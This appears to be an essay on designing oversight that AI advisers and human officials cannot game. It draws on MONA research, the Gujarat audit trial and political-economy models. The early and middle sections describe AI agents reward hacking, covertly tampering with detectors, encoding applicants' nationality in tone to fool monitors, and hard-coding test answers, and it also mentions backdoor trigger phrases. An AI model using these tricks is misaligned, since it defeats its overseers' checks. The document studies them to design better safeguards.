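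Most of the improvement came before decoupling. The approval agents looked only one step ahead, because the supervisor had already considered an action's later effects when marking it. They tampered when they came across the blocks while collecting apples, but didn't seek the blocks out. The detector did worse than either approval method. It had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent, but the new agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

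The supervisor in these tests was a neural network that had already learned the game from the true rewards. The agents needed about 100 million steps of training. A human supervisor would be slower and less accurate, and would have to imagine the consequences of actions the agent never took.

### Training one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", focuses on the one-step horizon. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it. An adviser might propose in March that the vaccine programme's managers write the official results, then in June propose a weak plan whose failures those managers will hide. Ordinary training would credit the March proposal with the approval that the June plan wins.

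MONA gives each action *a* in situation *s* only the score

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*).

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The March proposal now scores well only if the overseer can see a good reason for it. In causal influence diagram terms, the agent has no control incentive over later situations or rewards, but it still has one over the overseer's present forecast.

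The target is *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score in an undesired way by taking at least two steps, none of which would have been enough on its own. Farquhar and colleagues tried to produce it in three settings.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to solve it. The researchers scored the program by how many of those tests it passed. Another model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests and programs that did little more than pass them. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

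In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances did so 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training scored higher because it had learned to describe the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then used the harsher wording to decide whom to reject. The monitor rarely flagged this. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

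In the third, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera with one box could score with both. Agents that planned further ahead learned to do this more often. When the overseer's forecasts were good, MONA agents pushed in a single box, as intended. When the forecasts were noisy, agents had to look several steps ahead to do well, but at some planning horizon they still did well without cheating.

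For the approval in the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues then had a frozen copy of the decision-maker finish the task and used its score, instead of having a model rate how far a rewritten application hinted at nationality. The agent cheated again by coding nationality into its tone, and the frozen copy picked up the hint. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when somebody carries it out.

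Their warning about prediction markets applies to the president's adviser. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score, and raise the price. The overseer would then approve of the cheating without knowing about it. A skilled forecaster who predicts that plan D will be popular likewise gives the president a reason to approve of it without mentioning the managers' false reports.

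### What overseers can't appreciate

MONA prevents the agent from learning strategies that nobody understands, including good ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer probably wouldn't have rewarded it.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed the MONA researcher David Lindner in 2025, thinks this particular loss might be small. Commentators found the move strange but soon began to see its point. Some of the openings that Go programs discovered are harder to appreciate, but looking ten moves ahead is often enough to see their value. Lindner hopes that judging an idea is much easier than having it. He often recognises that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he wouldn't have thought of it himself.

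Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can do at least as well as imitating an expert if the approval comes from the expert's assessments of each position. With perfect assessments, it finds the best strategy. Neither result shows how much performance MONA would lose with a real overseer. Filan suggested measuring this by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgments and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur.

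*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when the overseer is imperfect. Heath first checked the original team's released data on neural networks in the box-pushing task. In that data, an ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did what its designers intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. This confirms the published contrast but isn't an independent replication, because Heath didn't retrain the agents.

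In new runs, Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned one, calculated as the predicted chance of intended behaviour minus the predicted chance of cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most set-ups only once. The best agent may have avoided cheating only because it had hardly learned the game, so it's still unclear whether a learned overseer would keep MONA safe.

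### Foreseeing the reward but not the trick

An overseer who thinks about the long term might reward a long-term manipulation. Filan raised a version of this objection with Lindner, crediting it to the researcher Richard Ngo. In the example, an AI is writing a book, and its overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest. The finished book will be propaganda for AI, but the overseer foresees only that it will sell well, or that they will enjoy it, and approves the paragraph. One-step training then rewards the start of a plan that takes hundreds of steps.

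Lindner accepted that the best possible strategy under MONA could involve manipulation of this kind. He doubted that training would find it, because the preparations for a trick usually look odd, and training discourages them if they look even slightly worse than honest work. Filan replied that training could reach such a strategy gradually. An AI that designs chemicals might happen to make one that leaves people slightly woozy and content. The overseer would foresee being pleased with it and approve, so the next chemical would be a little stronger. Lindner's only counterargument was that such accidents may be rare.

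They agreed that the danger arises when overseers foresee the high reward but not how it will come about. Overseers who don't foresee the reward have no reason to encourage the first step, and those who foresee the method can reject it. A president who hears that a new information office will make the vaccine programme popular, and doesn't ask how, foresees only the reward. A better forecast of the programme's popularity would make the office look more attractive. To see the danger, the president would need a forecast of what the office will do.

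### Manipulation within one step

An agent trained with MONA can still cheat within a single step, by flattering the overseer or by writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The second trick sometimes appeared in the programming experiment, and the researchers discouraged it by penalising long programs. They argue that overseers can catch one-step tricks more easily than multi-step ones because there is less to inspect. Designers should therefore keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately.

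Policy advice often fails that condition. If the adviser submits plan D as one document, the marginal districts and the managers' reports are part of the same step, so a one-step horizon offers no protection. The government would have to divide the plan and have somebody judge each part on its own merits. A president who is asked separately who should write the results may see no good reason to choose the managers. But a president who wants an ally to win may still approve the marginal districts for the wrong reason.

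Removing an incentive from training also doesn't remove motives the system already has. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model whose developers have given it a certain character might pursue long-term tricks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

### Judges who don't see the results

Conversely, judges who never see results may reward whatever sounds best. In a study by Liang and colleagues, simulated shoppers gave high ratings to a chatbot that lied about televisions. The same thing happened when chatbots recommended restaurants and courses. In all three settings, it helped to show raters a simulated outcome before they gave their ratings. A model trained this way only on shopping also did better on general tests of truthfulness. Even an inaccurate simulation can help if its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

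Farquhar and colleagues reply that lying to a shopper is a one-step trick, and that showing judges the outcomes encourages tricks that take several steps. For more capable systems, they would rather have judges evaluate decisions before seeing the outcomes, and find other ways to catch one-step tricks.

The two positions can be combined more easily than this exchange suggests. A president could watch a simulation of each vaccine plan before choosing one, to learn its likely results without living through them. Lindner pointed out that someone who watches a simulation of themselves taking a chemical and then approving of it will be suspicious, while someone who has already taken it may not be. The simulation should show how many people fall ill, not whether the president is pleased. It should also come from a model that the adviser can't influence, because the agent in the loan experiment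 learned to exploit the frozen copy that produced its approval.

A judge who rules in advance would still fail to recognise some successes. Suppose a president wrongly believes that challenge trials almost never work and distrusts any simulation in which they do. No verdict given in advance will correct that belief. Byrnes, in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, gives an everyday example with the same weakness. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking him honest, and Hugh would be impressed. But when Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so he drops it. A reader objected that if the imagined approval drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects it. Byrnes offers the example only as a clue to how such a judge might work in an AI.

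A government can correct some of its mistakes by using hindsight to test forecasts rather than to reward plans. If the forecaster gave challenge trials an 80% chance of success and similar forecasts have usually been right, the president has a reason to reconsider. The adviser that proposed the trials gets no extra credit for how anyone feels about them afterwards. This works only if someone other than the programme's managers records what happened.

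## Evaluators insulated from the decision they judge

A government can also keep the later review but assign it to a panel that the decision can't influence. Two years after the vaccine decision, the panel would look at the results and vote on whether it approves. The adviser would recommend whichever plan it predicts the panel will approve of. Unlike a president ruling in advance, the panel sees what actually happened. Anyone can also check the adviser's forecast for the adopted plan against the panel's vote, which isn't possible with a calculation of what an unchanged president would have said, because that president never gives a verdict.

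An *insulated evaluator* is a judge whose appointment, security, information and beliefs the decision under review can't affect. Five kinds of insulation each block a different way of gaining approval:

- Appointment: the plan can't change who sits on the panel. This defeats plan B, which puts factories in marginal districts so that an ally will give the verdict.
- Tenure and pay: members keep their seats and their income however they vote, so a plan can't remove critics or reward agreement.
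- Information: people outside the programme measure the results and decide which measurements the panel sees. This defeats plan C, whose managers write their own results.
- Persuasion: the leader, the managers and the adviser can't lobby members before the vote.
- Freedom to report: nobody can find out how a member voted, so nobody can punish a no.

Calling people independent isn't enough. Among company directors who had joined the board under the current chief executive, those classed as independent supervised no better than the others.

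### When only some channels are closed

Suppose half the panel's members judge plans as the president's ally would and half as the rival would. A plan's score is the average chance that a member approves it. If the government protects only the panel's information, the election still determines how many members judge as the ally would.

| What the government protects | A | B | C | D | Recommended plan |
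|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.615 | 0.624 | 0.696 | 0.821 | D |
| Appointment only | 0.615 | 0.480 | 0.696 | 0.696 | C or D |
| Information only | 0.615 | 0.624 | 0.480 | 0.624 | B or D |
| Appointment and information | 0.615 | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.480 | A |

If the panel's membership is fixed but it reads the managers' reports, it still prefers C to A. If it has honest evidence but the election can change its members, it still prefers B to A. Either reform alone only changes which bad plan the adviser recommends, and the vaccine's chance of working stays at 0.4. With both reforms, the adviser recommends A, which has a 0.7 chance of producing a working vaccine.

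The other kinds of insulation matter for the same reason. Plan A leads by 13.5 points in the last row, but a plan as weak as B could still overtake it by frightening enough critics on the panel into voting yes.

The insulation doesn't have to be perfect, though. Suppose a fraction λ of D's influence gets through, both on who judges and on what they see. D's score is then

0.48 + 0.36λ − 0.0192λ²,

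which stays below A's 0.615 as long as λ is less than about 0.38. A better plan with the same tricks could get past much stronger insulation. If D had a 0.68 chance of success instead of 0.4, it would overtake A once about 4% of its influence got through. But choosing it would then cost only two percentage points of success, so a small leak does little damage to any single decision.

### Six designs

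| Design | What it mainly protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A panel fixed in advance | Appointment | Everyone knows whom to persuade |
| A lottery for members after the decision | Appointment, and members from personal lobbying | A plan can still influence everyone in the pool |
| Judges from outside the jurisdiction | Appointment, tenure and pay | They know less about local life |
| Sealed ballots | Freedom to report | Nobody can check whether a member did the work |
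| An independent evidence service | Information | A government can cut its budget or its access |
| Simulated evaluators | Judges from everything that happens after the decision | The simulation may be wrong |

Choosing a review panel by lottery makes it much harder for a leader to win over a majority. Suppose the panel has nine members. If the government names them two years in advance, the leader has that long to win over five of them. If a lottery picks the nine from a pool of 90 just before the review, a leader who has won over five people in the pool has only about one chance in 350,000 of getting all five onto the panel. The leader would need to win over 45 to have an even chance of a friendly majority. But a false official report can reach all 90 at once, so the panel still needs honest evidence.

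A late lottery also shortens the time for lobbying. The effect of a single persuasive conversation tends to fade over several months, so members who have no contact with the leader's staff in the months before the vote may forget much of what they heard as ordinary citizens. The effects of repeated messages over two years could last longer.

Judges from abroad don't depend on the president for their jobs, but their governments may want something from the president or have a rival vaccine to sell. They also know less about what people in the country put up with.

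Sealed ballots have a small flaw. Publishing a unanimous count, such as nine–nil, reveals how each member voted, so the panel should announce only which side won.

An independent evidence service should commit to its measurements before it knows the results. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman describes a similar practice in science called *Registered Reports*, in which a journal accepts a study based on its plan and promises to publish whatever the study finds. He says that perhaps half the results in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat the work, while Registered Reports hold up about as well as their statistics imply. A vaccine service could likewise publish in advance the regions and outcomes it will measure, so that nobody can later pick the three best audits out of ten.

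A simulated evaluator is a model of how people judge that its developers freeze before the decision. At the review, it receives the evidence service's measurements and produces a verdict, which isn't influenced by life under the plan, the president's speeches or fear of losing a job. But an adviser that can consult the model freely may find plans that exploit its quirks, so the government should keep the final copy sealed until the review. Shulman also warns that a model can behave normally in every test and then change its behaviour when its input contains a secret phrase, and that nobody can yet reliably rule this out.

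These designs work best together. A lottery, an evidence service and sealed ballots would between them cover most of the five channels, though a national campaign could still persuade the whole pool.

### Auditors whom the polluter doesn't choose

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that could pollute heavily must have an environmental audit every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a reform of these audits (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

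Under the old system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported, even though the regulator could strike them off for filing false reports and an audit firm could serve the same factory for only three years in a row.

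The study covered 473 factories. For two years, a random half of them had audits under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees, so a factory couldn't withhold payment for a bad report.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
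- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported 93% of factories as meeting the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%.

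Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms signing up. The factories also responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

The trial insulated auditors' appointment, pay and information all at once, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some checks. The researchers also have non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself.

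Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat readings. Factories also knew the audit dates, so they could run their cleaning equipment on those days.

Suppose an audit reform as successful as Gujarat's cut the share of failures that the vaccine managers disguise by four-fifths, from 80% to 16%. Plan C would then score 0.523 and lose to A. But D would still score 0.663 and win if the election continued to decide who judges, so the reform wouldn't be enough on its own.

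The trial supports an independent evidence service more strongly than it supports a panel. A second team can repeat a pollution reading to find out who was wrong, but it can't check a judgment about whether a vaccine programme was worth its cost in the same way. If the government paid panel members for agreeing with a second panel, they would have a reason to guess that panel's opinion instead of giving their own.

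India has since adopted one part of the reform nationally. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors. The rules leave auditors' fees to later government guidelines. The government can also give auditors binding directions, and if an auditor's report conflicts with an official's, the official's report is final. These powers give the government a way to influence audits of projects it wants to succeed. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

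The scheme is too new to have results. The ministry put the National Productivity Council, another government body, in charge on 18 March 2026. In a notice dated 26 May, the council told would-be auditors that application forms would be available soon.

### Loan officers who expect a successor

People may also report bad news sooner if they know someone with no stake in the original decision will soon review it. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied 100 loan officers and 1,248 firms at a multinational bank in Argentina. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and then rated its risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5, so a bad rating reflected badly on the officer who gave it. The bank's policy was to give each firm a new officer after about three years.

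At the end of an officer's second year with a firm, the officer's ratings gave the bank very little information about default risk. Firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year, when a change of officer was expected soon, the difference in default rates was 28 percentage points. The ratings became more informative even when the officer ended up staying, so expecting a successor was enough to improve them. Separate ratings that a computer calculated from the firms' accounts and payment records showed no such pattern.

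The officers' careers explain this behavior. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed about 15% fewer firms. The drop was two to four times as large if the successor revealed the problem instead. The successor lost nothing by reporting bad news in the first six months, because nobody blamed the newcomer for the loan. Officers in the oldest quarter, whose reputations were presumably settled, didn't change their ratings as rotation approached. In the 2010 version, Hertzberg and colleagues add that the rotation policy made the bank's lending more sensitive to its officers' reports.

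This study tested tenure at a bank where a rule, not the officer, set the handover date. It suggests that a fixed handover can improve both the information a panel receives and the panel's own judgment. If the vaccine managers know that a new team will open their files in year two, they have a reason to report failures in year one.

That depends on the files containing useful information. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied a bank in India that also moved its loan officers after about three years. The officers made one-year loans to farmers who kept no accounts and paid no taxes, so a successor could rarely tell whether a bad loan was due to carelessness or bad luck. Loans from an officer's last six months were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, rising to 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month.

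The officers seem to have stopped taking care over loans that would fall due after they left. They were careful where a record existed, and as their departure approached, they became less likely to lend to farmers who had already defaulted. Bhowal and colleagues conclude that rotation helps when a successor can verify what happened and does harm when nobody can. A president who knows that strangers will review the vaccine programme has a similar reason to neglect whatever they can't measure.

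### What it costs to free judges from the public

Protecting a panel from punishment for its verdict also protects it when the verdict is bad. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) models when officials should answer to voters. It calls an official who faces re-election a politician and one who doesn't a judge.

The model has two periods, each with one decision between two options. Voters prefer the option they think is right, and are correct with probability *p*. An official knows which option is right for the public but shares the public's interests only with probability π. Officials want to choose the option they prefer and to stay in office.

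Suppose *p* is 0.6 and π is 0.7. If voters decide both questions, they can expect 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 right decisions. A judge follows their own preference both times, which gives 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. A politician who cares more about office than about the first decision will choose the popular option, win re-election and then follow their own preference, which gives 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3.

The politician does much better if voters are likely to find out before the election whether the first decision was right. Let *q* be the chance that they do, and let δ be the value the politician puts on staying in office relative to getting their way on the first decision. If δ*q* is greater than 1, even a politician with different interests has a reason to choose the right option in the first period. The expected number of right decisions then rises to 1 + 0.7 = 1.7, more than the judge achieves.

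Maskin and Tirole conclude that judges are most useful when voters know little about the question, when the answer is hard to learn and when results come slowly. A vaccine programme fits this description fairly well, since few voters can assess a challenge trial and some side effects take years to appear. Judges also seem more useful when a majority would otherwise do serious harm to a minority, for instance by approving a cheap programme that never reaches remote villages.

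An independent evidence service makes voters more likely to find out what happened, which strengthens the case for ordinary elections as well as for an insulated panel. Maskin and Tirole discuss bodies such as the US General Accounting Office, which assess the work of elected officials without sharing their power. They suggest that such bodies shouldn't face elections, because a monitor who needs votes may pander as the politician does. A panel could work the same way, with the president still answering to voters who have read its verdict.

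This arrangement is safer than one in which the adviser serves the panel. If the president always follows the adviser and the adviser always aims to please the panel, the panel in effect governs the country. Its members may want different things from the public, and their insulation protects those aims too. If each member shares the public's interests with probability 0.7, independently of the others, a majority of a nine-member panel will share them 90% of the time. But members from the same profession or city may share a bias, and a larger panel won't remove it.

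Members may also know too little. In the model, a judge has more reason than a politician to acquire information, since a politician can often win by following the polls. But this assumes that the judge cares about the outcome. A panel member with a guaranteed seat, a flat salary and a secret vote could skip the reading without anyone knowing. Shortening terms and publishing the panel's collective reasons would help a little, but would also give outsiders more chances to apply pressure.

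Maskin and Tirole find that officials who don't face voters should have less discretion than those who do, because an elected official's choices help voters decide whom to remove. A panel should therefore answer narrow questions, such as whether the programme protected enough people to justify its harms. The panel's verdict on the government as a whole should carry less weight.

The model assumes that everyone obeys the constitution, so it leaves out the loss of legitimacy. Voters who have just re-elected a president may not accept a contrary judgment from nine strangers, especially if the nine are chosen by lottery and vote in secret. A president who expects this can ignore the panel or campaign to abolish it.

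### Who appoints the panel

Whoever chooses the panel's members or writes the rules of the lottery may favor friends. If the evidence is honest, a bias that applies to every plan does surprisingly little harm. A panel made up entirely of people who judge like the president's ally would still prefer A, by 0.78 to 0.66, because they rate every plan more favorably. A panel of people who judge like the rival would also prefer A.

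The harm comes from a bias towards a particular option, such as a plan that favours the members' own cities. The government should therefore choose the members, or at least the method of selecting them, before it knows which options it will face.

Shulman's principle is that when two parties compete, one of them shouldn't supply the referee. An example Shulman gives is the US Federal Election Commission, which must include members from both parties. Requiring a large majority to approve appointments would have a similar effect, but it would also let either side block them.

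AI may make it easier for rivals to agree on the evidence. Shulman imagines each party training its own model to predict events accurately, with experts it trusts checking the work. If the models produce the same estimate of how many people the vaccine protected, neither party has to rely on the other's experts. This would help an evidence service more than a panel, because matching estimates of infections don't settle how much risk is worth taking to prevent them.

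A panel also needs protection from decisions about itself. Shulman makes a related point about military AI, that a system that refuses to join a coup is of little use if someone can illegally reprogram it. Similarly, a panel that the vaccine plan can't influence is no safeguard if it can be closed in next year's budget. Any proposal to change the panel, the evidence service or their funding should go through a separate procedure, and the adviser shouldn't be able to include one in a plan.

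### Decisions that reach everyone

Some decisions affect everyone who could evaluate them. Once a ruling party's history course has run for ten years, a lottery among young voters will pick people who took it. Evaluators from abroad would not have taken the course, but a decision about a war or a powerful new technology might change their lives too.

Simulated evaluators from before the decision would be unaffected by it, but their knowledge and values would be out of date. The less a decision has affected people, the less they know about living with it. Someone who has had the vaccine can say whether the side effects were bearable, while a foreign judge or a simulated evaluator would have to guess.

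A government could ask several groups to judge the programme and compare their answers. Suppose 80% of young voters approve, but only 45% of each of the other groups do: older voters, foreign judges and simulated citizens. The gap shows that something in the young voters' experience affects their approval, but that could be the party's lessons or something true that the others haven't understood. An adviser that aimed to raise the lowest of the four figures would gain nothing by raising only the young voters' approval, but any one group could then block a good plan.

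### Forecasts of the panel

The adviser picks the plan it forecasts the panel will rate highest, and that forecast can be wrong. The adviser may have very few past verdicts to learn from. The winner's curse also still applies when it chooses from a long list of plans, so the forecast for the chosen plan tends to be too high.

Suppose plans have a 50% chance of approval on average. The true chances vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the adviser's errors are independent with the same standard deviation. Among five plans, the one with the highest forecast will have a forecast of about 58% and a true chance of about 54%. Among 300 plans, the forecast will be about 70% and the true chance about 60%. The longer list produces a better plan, but its forecast is too high by ten points instead of four.

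A statistician could correct for errors this regular by moving each forecast halfway back to the average. That won't work if a few unusual plans produce much larger errors, for example because they would confuse the evidence service in a way that no past plan has. A long search is likely to find such plans, so staff should read the top few themselves and ask why the panel would like them. In the vaccine example, a plan that is certain to work has an honest score of 0.75, so any higher forecast must come from an error or from a channel that the government has failed to close.

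The panel doesn't have to review every decision. Auditors in Gujarat became more accurate even though the colleges repeated only a fifth of their readings, and nobody knew beforehand which fifth. A government could likewise pick decisions for review at random after carrying them out.

Catching a biased adviser this way would take a long time. To reliably tell a true approval rate of 60% from a forecast of 70%, the government would need about 170 verdicts, which would take 17 years at ten reviews a year. Panels could collect verdicts faster by also reviewing ministries' many smaller decisions, but an adviser that forecasts those accurately may still be wrong about the strange plan at the top of a list of 300.
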